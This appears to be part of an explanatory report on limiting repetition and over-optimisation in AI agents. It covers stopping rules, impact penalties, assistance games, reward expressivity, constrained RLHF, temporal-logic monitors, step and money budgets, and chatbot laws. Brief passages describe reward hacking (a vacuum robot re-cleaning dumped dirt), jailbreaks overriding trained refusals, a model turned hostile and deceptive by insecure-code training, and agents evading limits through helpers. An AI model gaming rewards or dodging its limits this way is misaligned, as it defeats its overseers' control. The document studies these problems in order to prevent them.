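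Even an exact answer would not limit repetition after training. KL divergence measures how much training has changed a model's choices, and it stays the same whether the model then acts once or a million times. An office assistant whose training stopped exactly at its peak could still send forty reminders if each looked good on its own.

### Stopping before the fall

Karwowski and colleagues looked for the same rise and fall in simple simulated worlds, such as grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. In each world they took a true reward and a series of increasingly inaccurate proxies, then trained an agent on each proxy under increasing optimisation pressure. The true reward ended below its peak in 19.3% of the experiments, so over-optimisation was common, but in most cases an agent could maximise an imperfect proxy without this fall.

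The explanation is geometric. Each policy is a point in a space whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each state, and each reward is a direction in that space. The possible policies fill a solid with flat sides. Training moves the policy in the proxy reward's direction until it hits a side, then along that side. If the true reward points in a slightly different direction, moving along the side can reduce the true reward.

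The paper derives a stopping rule from this. Imagine walkers who believe they should head north but could be wrong by up to 30 degrees. Walking north is safe, since it makes some progress whichever direction is correct. If a fence makes them veer off, they are still safe as long as they veer by less than 60 degrees, because their path is then less than 90 degrees from the correct one. Under this rule, training should stop when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin(θ) times its greatest possible value, where θ is the largest possible error in the proxy's direction. The threshold is half the greatest possible value for an error of 30 degrees, and about a sixth for 10 degrees.

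The rule prevented a fall in true reward in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of that reward, depending on the type and size of the world. It stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward might decline, even if most would still be rising. In the four-fifths of cases where the true reward would not have fallen, stopping early could only lose reward or make no difference. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

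The rule also needs a value for θ. If the designers underestimate θ, the agent may over-optimise as badly as it would without the rule. They can estimate θ by having experts judge the true reward directly, but Karwowski and colleagues say this may be expensive. Setting any limit on optimisation therefore requires some knowledge of how wrong the score is, much as setting a limit from a dose-response curve requires knowing how quickly harm builds up.

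Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) proposed finding the peak by training a model past it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version for language models. The developers first train a model on the proxy with no KL penalty and compare its scores with those of a gold model. They record the "proxy point", the proxy score at which the gold score is highest. They repeat this several times and keep the most cautious value.

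They then train the real model to reach that score while moving as little as possible from its starting point. The training maximises

−KL + μ · (proxy score − target),

and adjusts the weight μ as it goes. While the score is below the target, μ rises and the model works harder for reward. Once the score is above the target, μ falls and the pull back to the original model takes over. This turns the reward into something like a set point.

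The method suits a laboratory, where developers can ruin a trial model and discard it. It would be much less suitable for finding a safe limit on how many sleeping pills an agent may order. A fixed ceiling on the reward would avoid the trial runs, but only if someone already knew where to set it.

### A small reward for a means

A very small error in the reward for an act can cause trouble if the agent can repeat that act. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a simple world in which an agent must pass through an intermediate state to reach its real goal. The goal brings a large reward, M, but the agent must then wait a long time before it can try again. The proxy reward is correct everywhere except at the intermediate state, where it wrongly adds M/20. An agent that maximises the proxy reward stays in that state and never goes on to the goal.

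An office version might involve reports that need paperclips. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 100 for each finished report but can finish only one every thousand steps, an average of 0.1 per step. If the designers also give it 5 for each clip, because clips help to finish reports, it can get 5 at every step by making only clips. It then gets fifty times as much reward per step from making clips as from finishing reports.

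A limit on the behaviour itself would work well here. An agent that could collect the reward for at most five clips per report would soon have to go back to the report. Limiting optimisation may be the better general precaution, but designers can still usefully limit particular acts they already know an agent might repeat.

### A price on side effects

An impact penalty leaves the agent free to optimise but charges it for changing its surroundings. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed one of the best-known versions in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The agent receives a set of auxiliary goals besides its main one. For each action it estimates how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal afterwards, and compares this with how well it could do so after a baseline action, usually doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets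 out the method, which amounts to the reward

R(*s*, *a*) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(*s*, *a*₀).

R is the main reward in state *s* for action *a*, and *a*₀ is the baseline action. Qᵢ is the most the agent could go on to achieve on auxiliary goal *i*, and λ sets the size of the penalty for changing Qᵢ. The penalty applies equally to gains and losses in ability, so the agent has no incentive to collect resources that its task doesn't require. The auxiliary goals need not describe what people value. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that even random goals made agents behave cautiously in small grid worlds.

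Doing harm in many small steps can increase the total penalty, even though the penalty applies to one action at a time. Suppose that each clip earns a reward of 1 and uses a gram of wire from a coil of 1,000 grams, and that the value of the only auxiliary goal equals the number of grams left. With W grams left, the penalty for making a clip is λ/W. If λ is 5, the penalty is 0.005 for the first clip and rises as the coil shrinks, and the agent stops with 5 grams left. By then it has made 995 clips and incurred a total penalty of about 26. Making all 995 in a single action would have incurred a penalty of only about 5.

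So splitting up the work doesn't reduce the penalty in this case. The limit depends on λ and on the supply of wire. An agent with λ at 500 would stop at half the coil. If someone refilled the coil before every clip, each clip would incur a penalty of at most 0.005 and the agent would never stop. The baseline moves forward with the agent, so the thousandth clip is compared with a world that already contains 999, and the clips already in the drawer don't raise its penalty.

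Some small acts incur almost no penalty. The penalty measures changes in what the agent could achieve, and a reminder about the dentist hardly affects that, however much it annoys the person who receives it. Even forty reminders would incur very little. The penalty would become large only if the agent expected the next reminder to make its owner switch it off, because the agent could then no longer pursue any of its auxiliary goals.

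*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* presents a method that adjusts λ while the agent is running and guarantees a bound on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. Someone must still decide what counts as a bad outcome and what rate is acceptable. A rate of 1% would allow about a hundred bad outcomes in ten thousand actions, which might be tolerable for unwanted reminders but not for wrong orders of sleeping pills.

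## Learning the limits with the rest of human values

Somebody has to supply the number for a safe dose, a set point or an acceptable rate of bad outcomes. Some researchers would rather have the machine find such numbers itself by learning what people want. Few people tell a good human assistant how many reminders are too many, because the assistant can work it out. On this view, a system that had learned human values well would stop at the right point without being given a limit, and separate limits are a stopgap for systems that haven't learned them well.

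An AI that learned human values perfectly would, almost by definition, also learn when to stop repeating an action. But most methods for learning values assume that the value of a course of action is the sum of the values of its steps. Such a sum doesn't account for when an action has been repeated enough, unless the designers add this.

### Learning from what people do

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. If an office worker makes five paperclips and stops, the algorithm searches for rewards under which stopping at five was the best thing to do.

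*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) describes two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to align a robot. First, the robot might adopt the person's goal as its own. A robot that watches someone in the morning should learn that they want coffee, but it shouldn't want coffee itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot aim to maximise the person's reward. Second, the method assumes people act as efficiently as they would if nobody were learning from them. Good teaching is often inefficient, since a teacher stops to explain things and show where the spare coffee is.

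They instead propose a game in which a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), where *s* is the state of the world, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are their actions, and θ stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

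In one example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ is 0.52. Someone working alone would make two clips, because clips are worth slightly more. A robot that assumed the person was working that way would conclude only that θ is above 0.5. If it considered all such values equally likely, it would estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 clips, for a combined reward of about 47.8. If the person makes one clip and one staple instead, they earn 0.04 less on their own turn. But a robot that understands why they did so will infer that θ is near 0.5 and make 50 of each, which raises the total to 51.

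The robot in this example can learn which item the person prefers, but not when the person has enough. The state includes the number of clips and staples the person already owns, but the reward doesn't depend on it, so even a robot that knew θ exactly would keep making clips for as long as the game lasted. A robot can learn a limit only if some of the goals it considers possible include a limit.

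### A wall of the right height

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used goals that do contain limits. Its assistant helps a player build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, without seeing the plan. The building site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types (counting air), so there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Earlier studies of assistance games had used fewer than 20. An action earns 1 point if it brings the building closer to the plan and loses 1 if it moves the building further away, so adding a block to a finished house loses a point.

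In one episode, the assistant built the walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked out the correct height and removed the others. Supporters of the approach hope for this kind of result, because a single correction taught the assistant where to stop along the whole wall.

The researchers first tried a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, and it produced an assistant that built almost nothing. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned that building was a bad idea. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, predicts the player's actions and the rewards separately, then plans ahead using those predictions. With a simulated player, it gave these results:

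| | Player alone | With PPO | With AssistanceZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the house completed | 70.8% | 71.6% | 79.8% |
| Building actions by the player | 200 | 203 | 158 |
| Share of the house built by the assistant | – | 0.0% | 27.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the trained assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. But the researchers had taught it what houses look like from a collection of real designs, all of them finite. Nobody has a comparable collection showing how many reminders each person wants.

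The same reward can be used to decide when an assistant should ask how many clips are wanted. Suppose an office wants three, five or seven clips, and the assistant thinks each number equally likely. It should make the fourth and fifth clips, because the chance that the office wants them is two in three, but not the sixth, because that chance is only one in three. Without asking, the assistant would make five clips and score 11/3 on average. If it asked first, it would score 5 on average, so it should ask if the interruption reduces the reward by less than 4/3. Repeated questions can also become a nuisance, so a sensible assistant would ask once rather than before every clip.

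The incentive to ask disappears when the assistant is confident, even if it is wrong. If it considered only goals of 50, 60 and 70 clips possible, it would make the first 50 without asking, since every one of those goals requires them. Uncertainty about the goal protects people only when the true goal, or something close to it, is among the possibilities the assistant considers.

The assistant also has to assume something about how people behave. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a game with only two possible goals, each a shape made of blocks. Even there, what the robot should conclude from a placed block depends on the person's whole strategy. Someone who puts a block to one side may be building the wider shape or giving the robot a clue.

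*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by several of the researchers behind the 2016 paper, describes a related method that treats the reward a programmer writes as evidence of what the programmer wanted. It could help with a textbook case that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention, in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so it dumps the same dirt and cleans it up over and over. Suppose the programmer tested this reward with a robot that couldn't empty its own bag. A reward for each gram collected and a reward for a clean floor would then have produced the same behaviour. In a home where the robot can empty its bag, the two rewards lead to different plans. A cautious robot would consider both and choose a plan that does reasonably well under either, which means cleaning the floor once and leaving the dirt in the bag. As in the clip example, this only works if the robot thinks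 of the second possibility.

### Two seconds at a time

Henry and colleagues complain that reinforcement learning from human feedback judges "singular actions in binary terms", but they base this on a paper about safe reinforcement learning with binary feedback. Elsewhere they cite the work that made learning from human preferences practical for modern systems.

That work is Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The person could prefer either clip, call them equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers then trained a network to give every step a reward, *r*, so that these rewards predicted the choices:

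P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(Σ*r*₁) / (e^(Σ*r*₁) + e^(Σ*r*₂)).

Here Σ*r*₁ and Σ*r*₂ are the total rewards for the two clips. Henry and colleagues therefore misdescribe the original method, in which people compared stretches of behaviour and the result was a graded reward. Christiano and colleagues also tried single frames on the robot tasks, but found they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. Henry and colleagues' description fits chatbots better, since people usually rate one answer at a time, but developers now also train agents on whole tasks. A programming agent, for instance, may take many steps and get its reward at the end if the finished program passes its tests.

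Still, the complaint is based on a real weakness. Suppose people always prefer one reminder to none, and one reminder to forty. These answers are consistent, but a sum of per-step rewards cannot represent them if the network's input is only the current step, because every reminder then gets the same reward, *x*. The first preference requires a positive *x* and the second a negative one. With equal numbers of both comparisons, the best fit is an *x* of about −0.11, so an agent trained on this reward would send no reminders.

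The problem goes away if each step includes the number of reminders already sent, because the network can then give the first a positive reward and the fortieth a negative one. The network also needs clips that show a fortieth reminder. However, Christiano and colleagues found that the system learned more from a longer clip than from a short one but less per frame, so they used the shortest clips that people could judge efficiently. Two seconds of video would never show a habit that becomes annoying over a month.

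Their agents also had little chance to learn about stopping. Episodes in these simulations normally end when the robot falls over or the player loses, but the researchers removed such endings because they reveal something about the task. One simulated robot learned from 900 comparisons, in under an hour, to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. Its trainers wanted this, but the method gave it no way to learn when it had done enough backflips.

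When the researchers collected feedback only at the start of training, unwanted repetition appeared in the game Pong. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Collecting feedback throughout training is a good remedy because people can object to a new habit once it appears.

Rewards for whole tasks go further, because they can penalise an agent for sending forty reminders within one task. But they can't penalise it for sending one reminder in each of forty tasks, unless each task includes a record of the others.

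### One reminder, morning or afternoon

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a Markov reward can express. Such a reward is given at each step and depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. The researchers defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of complete sequences of states and actions. For each definition, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

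One of their examples can be adapted to repetition. Suppose an agent should send exactly one reminder a day, in the morning or the afternoon, and its state includes only the time of day. Let *m* be the extra reward for sending a reminder in the morning and *a* the extra reward for sending one in the afternoon.

| Policy | Total extra reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 0 | No |
| Morning only | *m* | Yes |
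| Afternoon only | *a* | Yes |
| Both | *m* + *a* | No |

Both *m* and *a* have to be above zero, or one of the acceptable policies would be no better than sending nothing. But then sending both reminders always earns more than sending either one. Abel and colleagues give a similar example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If its state is just its position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

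These failures are common in small random environments, most of which had four states and three actions. For each setting the researchers tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies, and in nearly every setting a Markov reward could express only some of them. Their algorithms find a suitable reward in reasonable time if one exists and otherwise report that there is none. A designer could use them to check whether an intended limit fits the agent's state before training begins. The check would have to cover every office where the agent will work, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that suits both.

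The proof doesn't cover rewards that depend on history, so it doesn't show that rewards can't express human goals, though it is sometimes read that way. Abel and colleagues excluded them partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast that such rewards may be hard to learn. In the reminder example, the designer only has to add to the state whether the agent has already sent a reminder today. The reward can then be 1 for the first reminder and -1 for the second. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple way of constructing states resolves one of the published counterexamples.

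*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares other ways to specify goals. It proves that Markov rewards cannot rank policies that use two actions once each above policies that use the same action twice. Reward machines, which are rewards with a small memory, can do this, and so can linear temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events. But in a predictable world, a rule in that language only sorts an agent's fixed policies into two groups, those that satisfy it and those that don't. It could set a safe limit of ten clips or demand exactly five, but it could not rank five clips above seven and seven above twelve, because that takes three levels.

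Designers may not know which facts the memory should hold. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, trained a reward model to work this out. Their model receives a whole run of behaviour with a single overall score. It learns a reward for each step together with a hidden state, *h*, which it updates as the run goes on:

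total score = Σ R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *h*ₜ₊₁), where *h*ₜ₊₁ = δ(*h*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

The function δ determines what the model stores in memory. This memory could represent something in the world, such as the number of clips in a drawer, or something in the person, such as built-up irritation. In principle, such a model could learn from people's scores the sort of after-effects that Henry and colleagues build into their equations by hand.

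Early and colleagues tested the model on five tasks. In one, the agent is rewarded for reaching a treasure only if it has collected a key first. In another, the reward depends on how long the agent spent in a charging zone. The model recovered the hidden information accurately, and agents trained with it did as well as, or sometimes better than, agents with direct access to the true rewards.

This shows that a reward model can learn from overall scores that the past matters, which it must do to learn a limit. But the scores came from a formula, since experiments with people are expensive. The researchers also knew that two numbers were enough to represent the hidden state in every task, and gave the model two. They reset the memory at the start of each episode, so an assistant built this way would begin every day with no memory of the reminders it had already sent.

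### Values in writing

Written instructions avoid the problem of adding up steps, because ordinary language can state a limit directly, without a formula, as in "don't remind people again about something they have dealt with."

*Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2022) introduced a way to train a language model using a short list of principles written by people. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, and the developers train it on the improved answers. The model then uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices replace human judgements about which answer is less harmful.

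Two projects have tried to give the public a say in such a list. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran Collective Constitutional AI, which asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them. About half of the resulting document overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on it showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's document, and was about as good at language and mathematics.

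Moral graph elicitation, which Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed in 2024, asks people what they would pay attention to when making a particular choice, and treats their answers as values. Participants then judge whether a person who moved from one value to another would have become wiser. These judgments form a graph that gives more influence to the values people consider wiser. In a trial with 500 Americans on three divisive questions, including one about abortion, 89% said the process represented them well.

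These experiments dealt mostly with single answers, so Henry and colleagues have a point about one-off decisions. But a moral graph depends on context, and that context can include the fact that a person has already had two reminders. The main obstacle is that somebody has to think of asking about such cases.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, covers long-running work. When no human knows that a process is still running, or when activity keeps growing around a question that is already settled, the constitution encourages Claude to bring the work to an "orderly close" or get a person's attention before going on. It sets no numerical limit, so Claude has to judge for itself when a question is settled.

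OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, relies less on judgement. The September 2025 version says an agent and its user should agree on a "scope of autonomy". The scope covers the smaller goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must pause for approval. It also includes a "shutdown timer", a time or condition at which the work ends unless the user renews it.

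The two approaches would fail in different ways. An agent with a timer may send forty reminders before the time runs out. An agent that relies on judgement may decide that the matter isn't settled, especially if it has lost track of what it has done. Using both seems sensible, and the timer is useful even if the agent's values are good.

Developers also have to train the model to follow a written rule. They turn the document into examples and scores, and the model learns from those. If the examples are mostly short conversations, the model may be able to explain the rule about settled questions without having practised applying it on the second day of a long task.

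### Whether language models hold values

Some people think language models have largely solved the value-loading problem as Bostrom described it. Before about 2022, nobody knew how to give a computer a usable definition of happiness. Current models learn the word from its use in enormous amounts of text, and they can usually tell what a person means by a vague request. A little training on human feedback then makes them act on that meaning. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models this way, and people preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

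Critics reply that understanding values is different from holding them. Their main evidence is the jailbreak, a piece of text that gets a model to do things its training taught it to refuse. They argue that a system has not internalised the values behind its trained behaviour if text alone can push it out of that behaviour, as it can with any current language model. Value loading means getting a system to internalise values, so they conclude that nobody has solved it.

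The second step is the weakest. People also do things they would normally refuse to do when they are pressured or deceived, and we don't usually conclude that they had no values. Reliability comes in degrees, and a model that behaves well except under a carefully designed attack is more trustworthy than one that misbehaves at random. But the critics are right that a strong tendency falls short of Bostrom's standard, which requires the agent to pursue the value as its final goal.

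Researchers trained a model on the narrow task of writing insecure computer code, and it became hostile and deceptive in unrelated conversations. This suggests that the model had a general idea of good and bad conduct, since so much of its behaviour reversed at once, but also that a small amount of training can undo value loading.

Defenders of the more optimistic view can accept that jailbreaks matter. A language model that describes human values well could still be one part of a larger system, even if clever text can mislead it. Another part could make plans and check them against that description, and further safeguards could stop the system when something looks wrong. On this account, describing values and making an agent stick to them are separate problems, and only the first is close to being solved.

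Current models may already describe limits on repetition well enough. A model can easily explain that forty reminders about one dentist's appointment are too many. An agent that sends them anyway probably understands etiquette well enough, but it may have lost count or judged each reminder separately. The short memory of many systems makes counting harder, though it makes one part of value loading easier, because the values have to stay stable only until the conversation ends. How often real agents fail in this way has to be measured.

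### The same behaviour, different wants

Even an excellent learner faces a problem that more data can't solve. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that behaviour alone does not determine what a person wants. They describe a person as a combination of a reward, R, and a planner, *p*, which turns the reward into a policy, π:

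π = *p*(R).

A learner sees only a person's behaviour, π. Suppose an office manager keeps buying paperclips until there are fifty in the drawer. She may want fifty and be good at getting what she wants, she may want five and buy the rest out of habit, or she may want as few as possible and always act against that goal. All three explanations predict the same purchases, so watching her buy more clips won't help the learner choose between them.

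Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do in such cases, doesn't work here. A planner that always does whatever brings the most immediate reward, combined with a reward for doing exactly what the manager does, reproduces her behaviour and takes hardly any more space to describe than the behaviour itself. A planner that ignores rewards and follows her policy has an equally short description. An accurate account is usually longer because it has to include her real preferences and mistakes. A learner that favoured simplicity would therefore tend to choose an explanation that reveals nothing about what she wants.

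People work out each other's preferences all the time, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't deny this. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about human rationality that observation alone can't supply. People share many of these assumptions. For example, most of us would take regret as a sign of a mistake and give some weight to what the manager says she needs.

A second reply is that language models learn from what people have written about their wishes and regrets as well as from what people do. This probably gives them most of the assumptions a human observer would use. It doesn't refute the proof, because a model still needs a reason to believe the manager when she says she has too many clips but not when she says this purchase is the last. Developers provide that reason, deliberately or not, when they choose which answers to reward in training.

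The proof matters more for repetition than for most other questions about values, because people most often doubt that behaviour reflects what someone wants when it is excessive. Henry and colleagues argue that people tend to overvalue immediate pleasure, so a system that used human emotional responses as a reward could copy addictions too. A person who watches short videos for three hours every night might be enjoying a hobby or failing to stop. A system that learned from viewing time would keep showing videos, while one that learned from what people say the next morning might stop after twenty minutes.

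It can also be unclear why someone stopped. The office worker who made five clips may have had all the clips they needed or run out of wire. People also stop work because they are tired or the shop has closed. Data on when people stop, without their reasons, would not show a machine which of these limits to keep once it could work all night.

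## Limits imposed from outside the value system

Safety engineers and legislators tend to favour limits that people can set and check without knowing what the system values. For example, an office can lock its stationery cupboard without knowing which limits its machine has learned, and the lock works equally well whether the machine would take five paper clips or five million. The film regulator that Henry and colleagues built is a mild example, since it holds back horror films without changing how the recommender works.

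Designers may impose some of these limits only during training, after which the limits exist only as habits the system has learned. Others remain permanently outside the system, such as a separate program that blocks its actions or a law that binds the company running it.

### A budget for harm

Engineers often start from a constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary decision process the agent collects a reward, *r*, at each step and tries to get the highest total. The constrained version adds a cost, *c*, at each step and a budget, *d*:

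maximise E[Σ*r*] while keeping E[Σ*c*] ≤ *d*,

where E means the average over many runs. For the office, the cost could be 1 per clip and the budget 5. A fixed reward per clip could never tell the agent to stop at five, but a fixed cost per clip can, because the costs add up until they reach the budget. Keeping the cost apart from the reward also means that no gain in reward, however large, can justify going over the budget.

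However, the budget applies only to the average. For the office worker in the earlier example, *n* clips had a total benefit of *n*(11 − *n*)/2. The agent could meet the same budget in very different ways:

| Policy | Average clips per day | Average benefit per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 clips every day | 5 | 15 |
| 10 clips on half the days, none on the rest | 5 | 2.5 |
| 50 clips on one day in ten | 5 | −97.5 |
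| 1,000 clips on one day in 200 | 5 | −2,472.5 |

If the agent's own reward is 1 per clip, all four policies score the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer the harmless one.

A designer can turn a limit on the average into a hard limit by counting only the clips after the fifth and requiring the average of that count to be zero. The count can't be negative, so its average is zero only if the agent never makes a sixth clip. To obey such a limit, the agent again has to keep track of how many clips it has made.

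### How training finds the price

Dai and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They collected separate human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second. They then trained a language model to be as helpful as possible while its expected cost stayed within a limit. To do this they used a Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a price, λ. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the combined score as

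E[*r* − λ(*c* − *d*)].

The right penalty weight doesn't have to be known in advance. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes a procedure that adjusts the model and the weight in turn. The weight rises when the average harm score is over the limit and falls, though never below zero, when the score is under it.

Suppose an office agent gets a reward of 11 − *n* for its *n*th clip, so it would make ten if clips were free. The budget is five clips, and after each round the price per clip changes by half the difference between the number made and the budget.

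| Round | Price per clip | Clips made |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The penalty per clip then stays at 5 because each clip is worth less to the agent than the one before. If every clip earned 1 and the agent could make at most ten a day, it would make ten whenever the penalty was below 1 and none whenever it was above. The penalty would keep crossing 1, so the agent would alternate between ten clips and none. Ordinary training could therefore produce the second policy in the earlier table even without bad luck.

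Costs assigned to a language model's outputs can also cancel out. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) starts with a limit on the cost of a model's outputs, then relaxes it to a limit on the expected cost. In its description of Safe RLHF, costs can be negative as well as positive. If the limit is zero, nine very harmless answers at −1 each would therefore offset one harmful answer at 9. The paper mainly criticizes the resources Safe RLHF needs, since it has to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself.

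Later work has tried to make the limit firmer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a formal guarantee, which Safe RLHF lacks, of how likely the trained model is to satisfy the constraint. A developer can use the guarantee to judge how far to trust the training, but it doesn't cap what the model does in each run. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the changing penalty with a fixed one. In the office example, the sixth clip is worth 5 to the agent, so a fixed penalty on every clip after the fifth would have to be more than 5 to stop the agent at five clips, and with a penalty of 4.5 it would make six.

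*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes its answer. It also mentions RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of costs, which bears on the problem with averages. An agent that makes ten clips half the time and none otherwise has the same average as one that always makes five, but it is much more likely to exceed five, so it would fail a test of the whole distribution.

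All this work on language models scores harm for one response to one prompt, so the score can miss repetition just as a reward for single answers does. Where the method works by training, nothing enforces the limit on harm afterwards. The model has learned to weigh harm against reward, and people have to trust that learned behaviour much as they would trust any other value the model had learned.

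### At most five in any hour

A designer can write a rule such as "at most five reminders in any hour" in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. Take a simpler rule, that an agent may send at most one reminder in any three minutes. If each step is a minute, the rule is

G(send → (N ¬send ∧ N N ¬send)).

G means "at every step", N means "at the next step, if there is one", and ¬ means "not". The formula therefore requires that after sending a reminder, the agent sends none for the next two minutes.

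A computer can translate such a formula into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks the part of the past the rule depends on. The automaton can get large. If an agent can send one reminder a minute, there are about 5.5 million possible patterns of up to five reminders in the previous 59 minutes. A handwritten monitor can enforce the same rule by storing only the times of the last five reminders. When the agent asks to send another, the monitor blocks the request if the fifth most recent reminder went out less than an hour ago.

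The exact wording of a limit matters. A limit of five reminders per clock hour would let the agent send five just before ten o'clock and five just after, so people could get ten reminders in ten minutes without the agent breaking the rule.

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) studies how a learning agent can follow rules of this kind. The name comes from a science-fiction device that restrains robots. In the paper's set-up, the agent and the authority that restrains it look at different features of the same world. An office agent might see only its calendar and task list, for example, while the authority counts the messages that arrive in people's inboxes. The authority writes its rules in terms of what it can see, so it can limit repetition by counting the messages that annoy people. An agent that got another program to send its reminders would still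 use up its allowance.

De Giacomo and colleagues show that an agent with a restraining bolt can learn its task while conforming to the rules "as much as possible". The bolt shapes the agent's goals during learning, so the agent may still break a rule when it can't find a way to satisfy everything. Unlike the bolt, a blocking monitor doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, but it works only if every reminder has to pass through it.

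Most rules about repetition need exceptions. For example, someone who has had five reminders would still want a sixth message if the building was on fire. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses a logic of obligation and permission in which one rule can override another. A program called a normative supervisor translates the situation and the rules into this logic, and a theorem prover checks whether the agent has broken a rule. If it has, the supervisor punishes it during training. Neufeld reports that the method was effective whatever the size of the punishment, so designers would not have to guess how large to make it, as they do with a fixed penalty. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) proposes an end-to-end pipeline for agents that follow norms.

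### Steps, money and time

Most people who run agents use a much simpler limit, a cap on the resources an agent can consume. An agent built on a language model works in a loop. A controlling program sends the model a record of the task so far, the model chooses an action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the record. Because the loop is ordinary software, the program can count the steps and stop after fifty, even if the model chooses to continue.

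A limit on money works differently from a limit on steps, because the model has to read a longer record at each step, which makes each step cost more than the last. If the first step costs 1 cent and each later step costs a cent more than the one before, *n* steps cost *n*(*n* + 1)/2 cents. A $5 budget then pays for 31 steps, but a $10 budget pays for only 44. A money limit therefore restricts long runs most, which is useful if the worry is an agent that never finishes.

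Time limits stop an agent that has been forgotten, even if it is using few steps. The shutdown timer in OpenAI's Model Spec is an example. Time limits do little about speed, since a program can send a thousand emails in a minute.

General budgets, such as caps on steps or spending, don't count the behaviour that people care about. If an agent's email tool accepts a list, the agent can send forty reminders in one step for a few cents. A designer worried about reminders should count reminders, and use the general budgets to catch problems that nobody thought of.

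An agent can also exceed its budget by starting new runs or creating helpers. An agent with 50 steps that starts ten helpers with 50 steps each has 550 steps in total. Helpers and successive runs of the same task should draw on a single shared budget.

Stopping an agent can also do harm. If the budget runs out after an agent has cancelled a dental appointment but before it has booked the new one, the patient has no appointment. One remedy is to warn the agent when it has a few steps left, so that it can finish safely or hand over to a person. This relies on the agent to use the warning sensibly, but the hard stop still applies if it doesn't.

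### Time limits for companion chatbots

A few limits on repetition are already law. Most apply to companion chatbots, which hold continuing, human-like conversations with users. Twelve American states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws deal mainly with disclosure, crises and child safety, and time limits are a small part of them.

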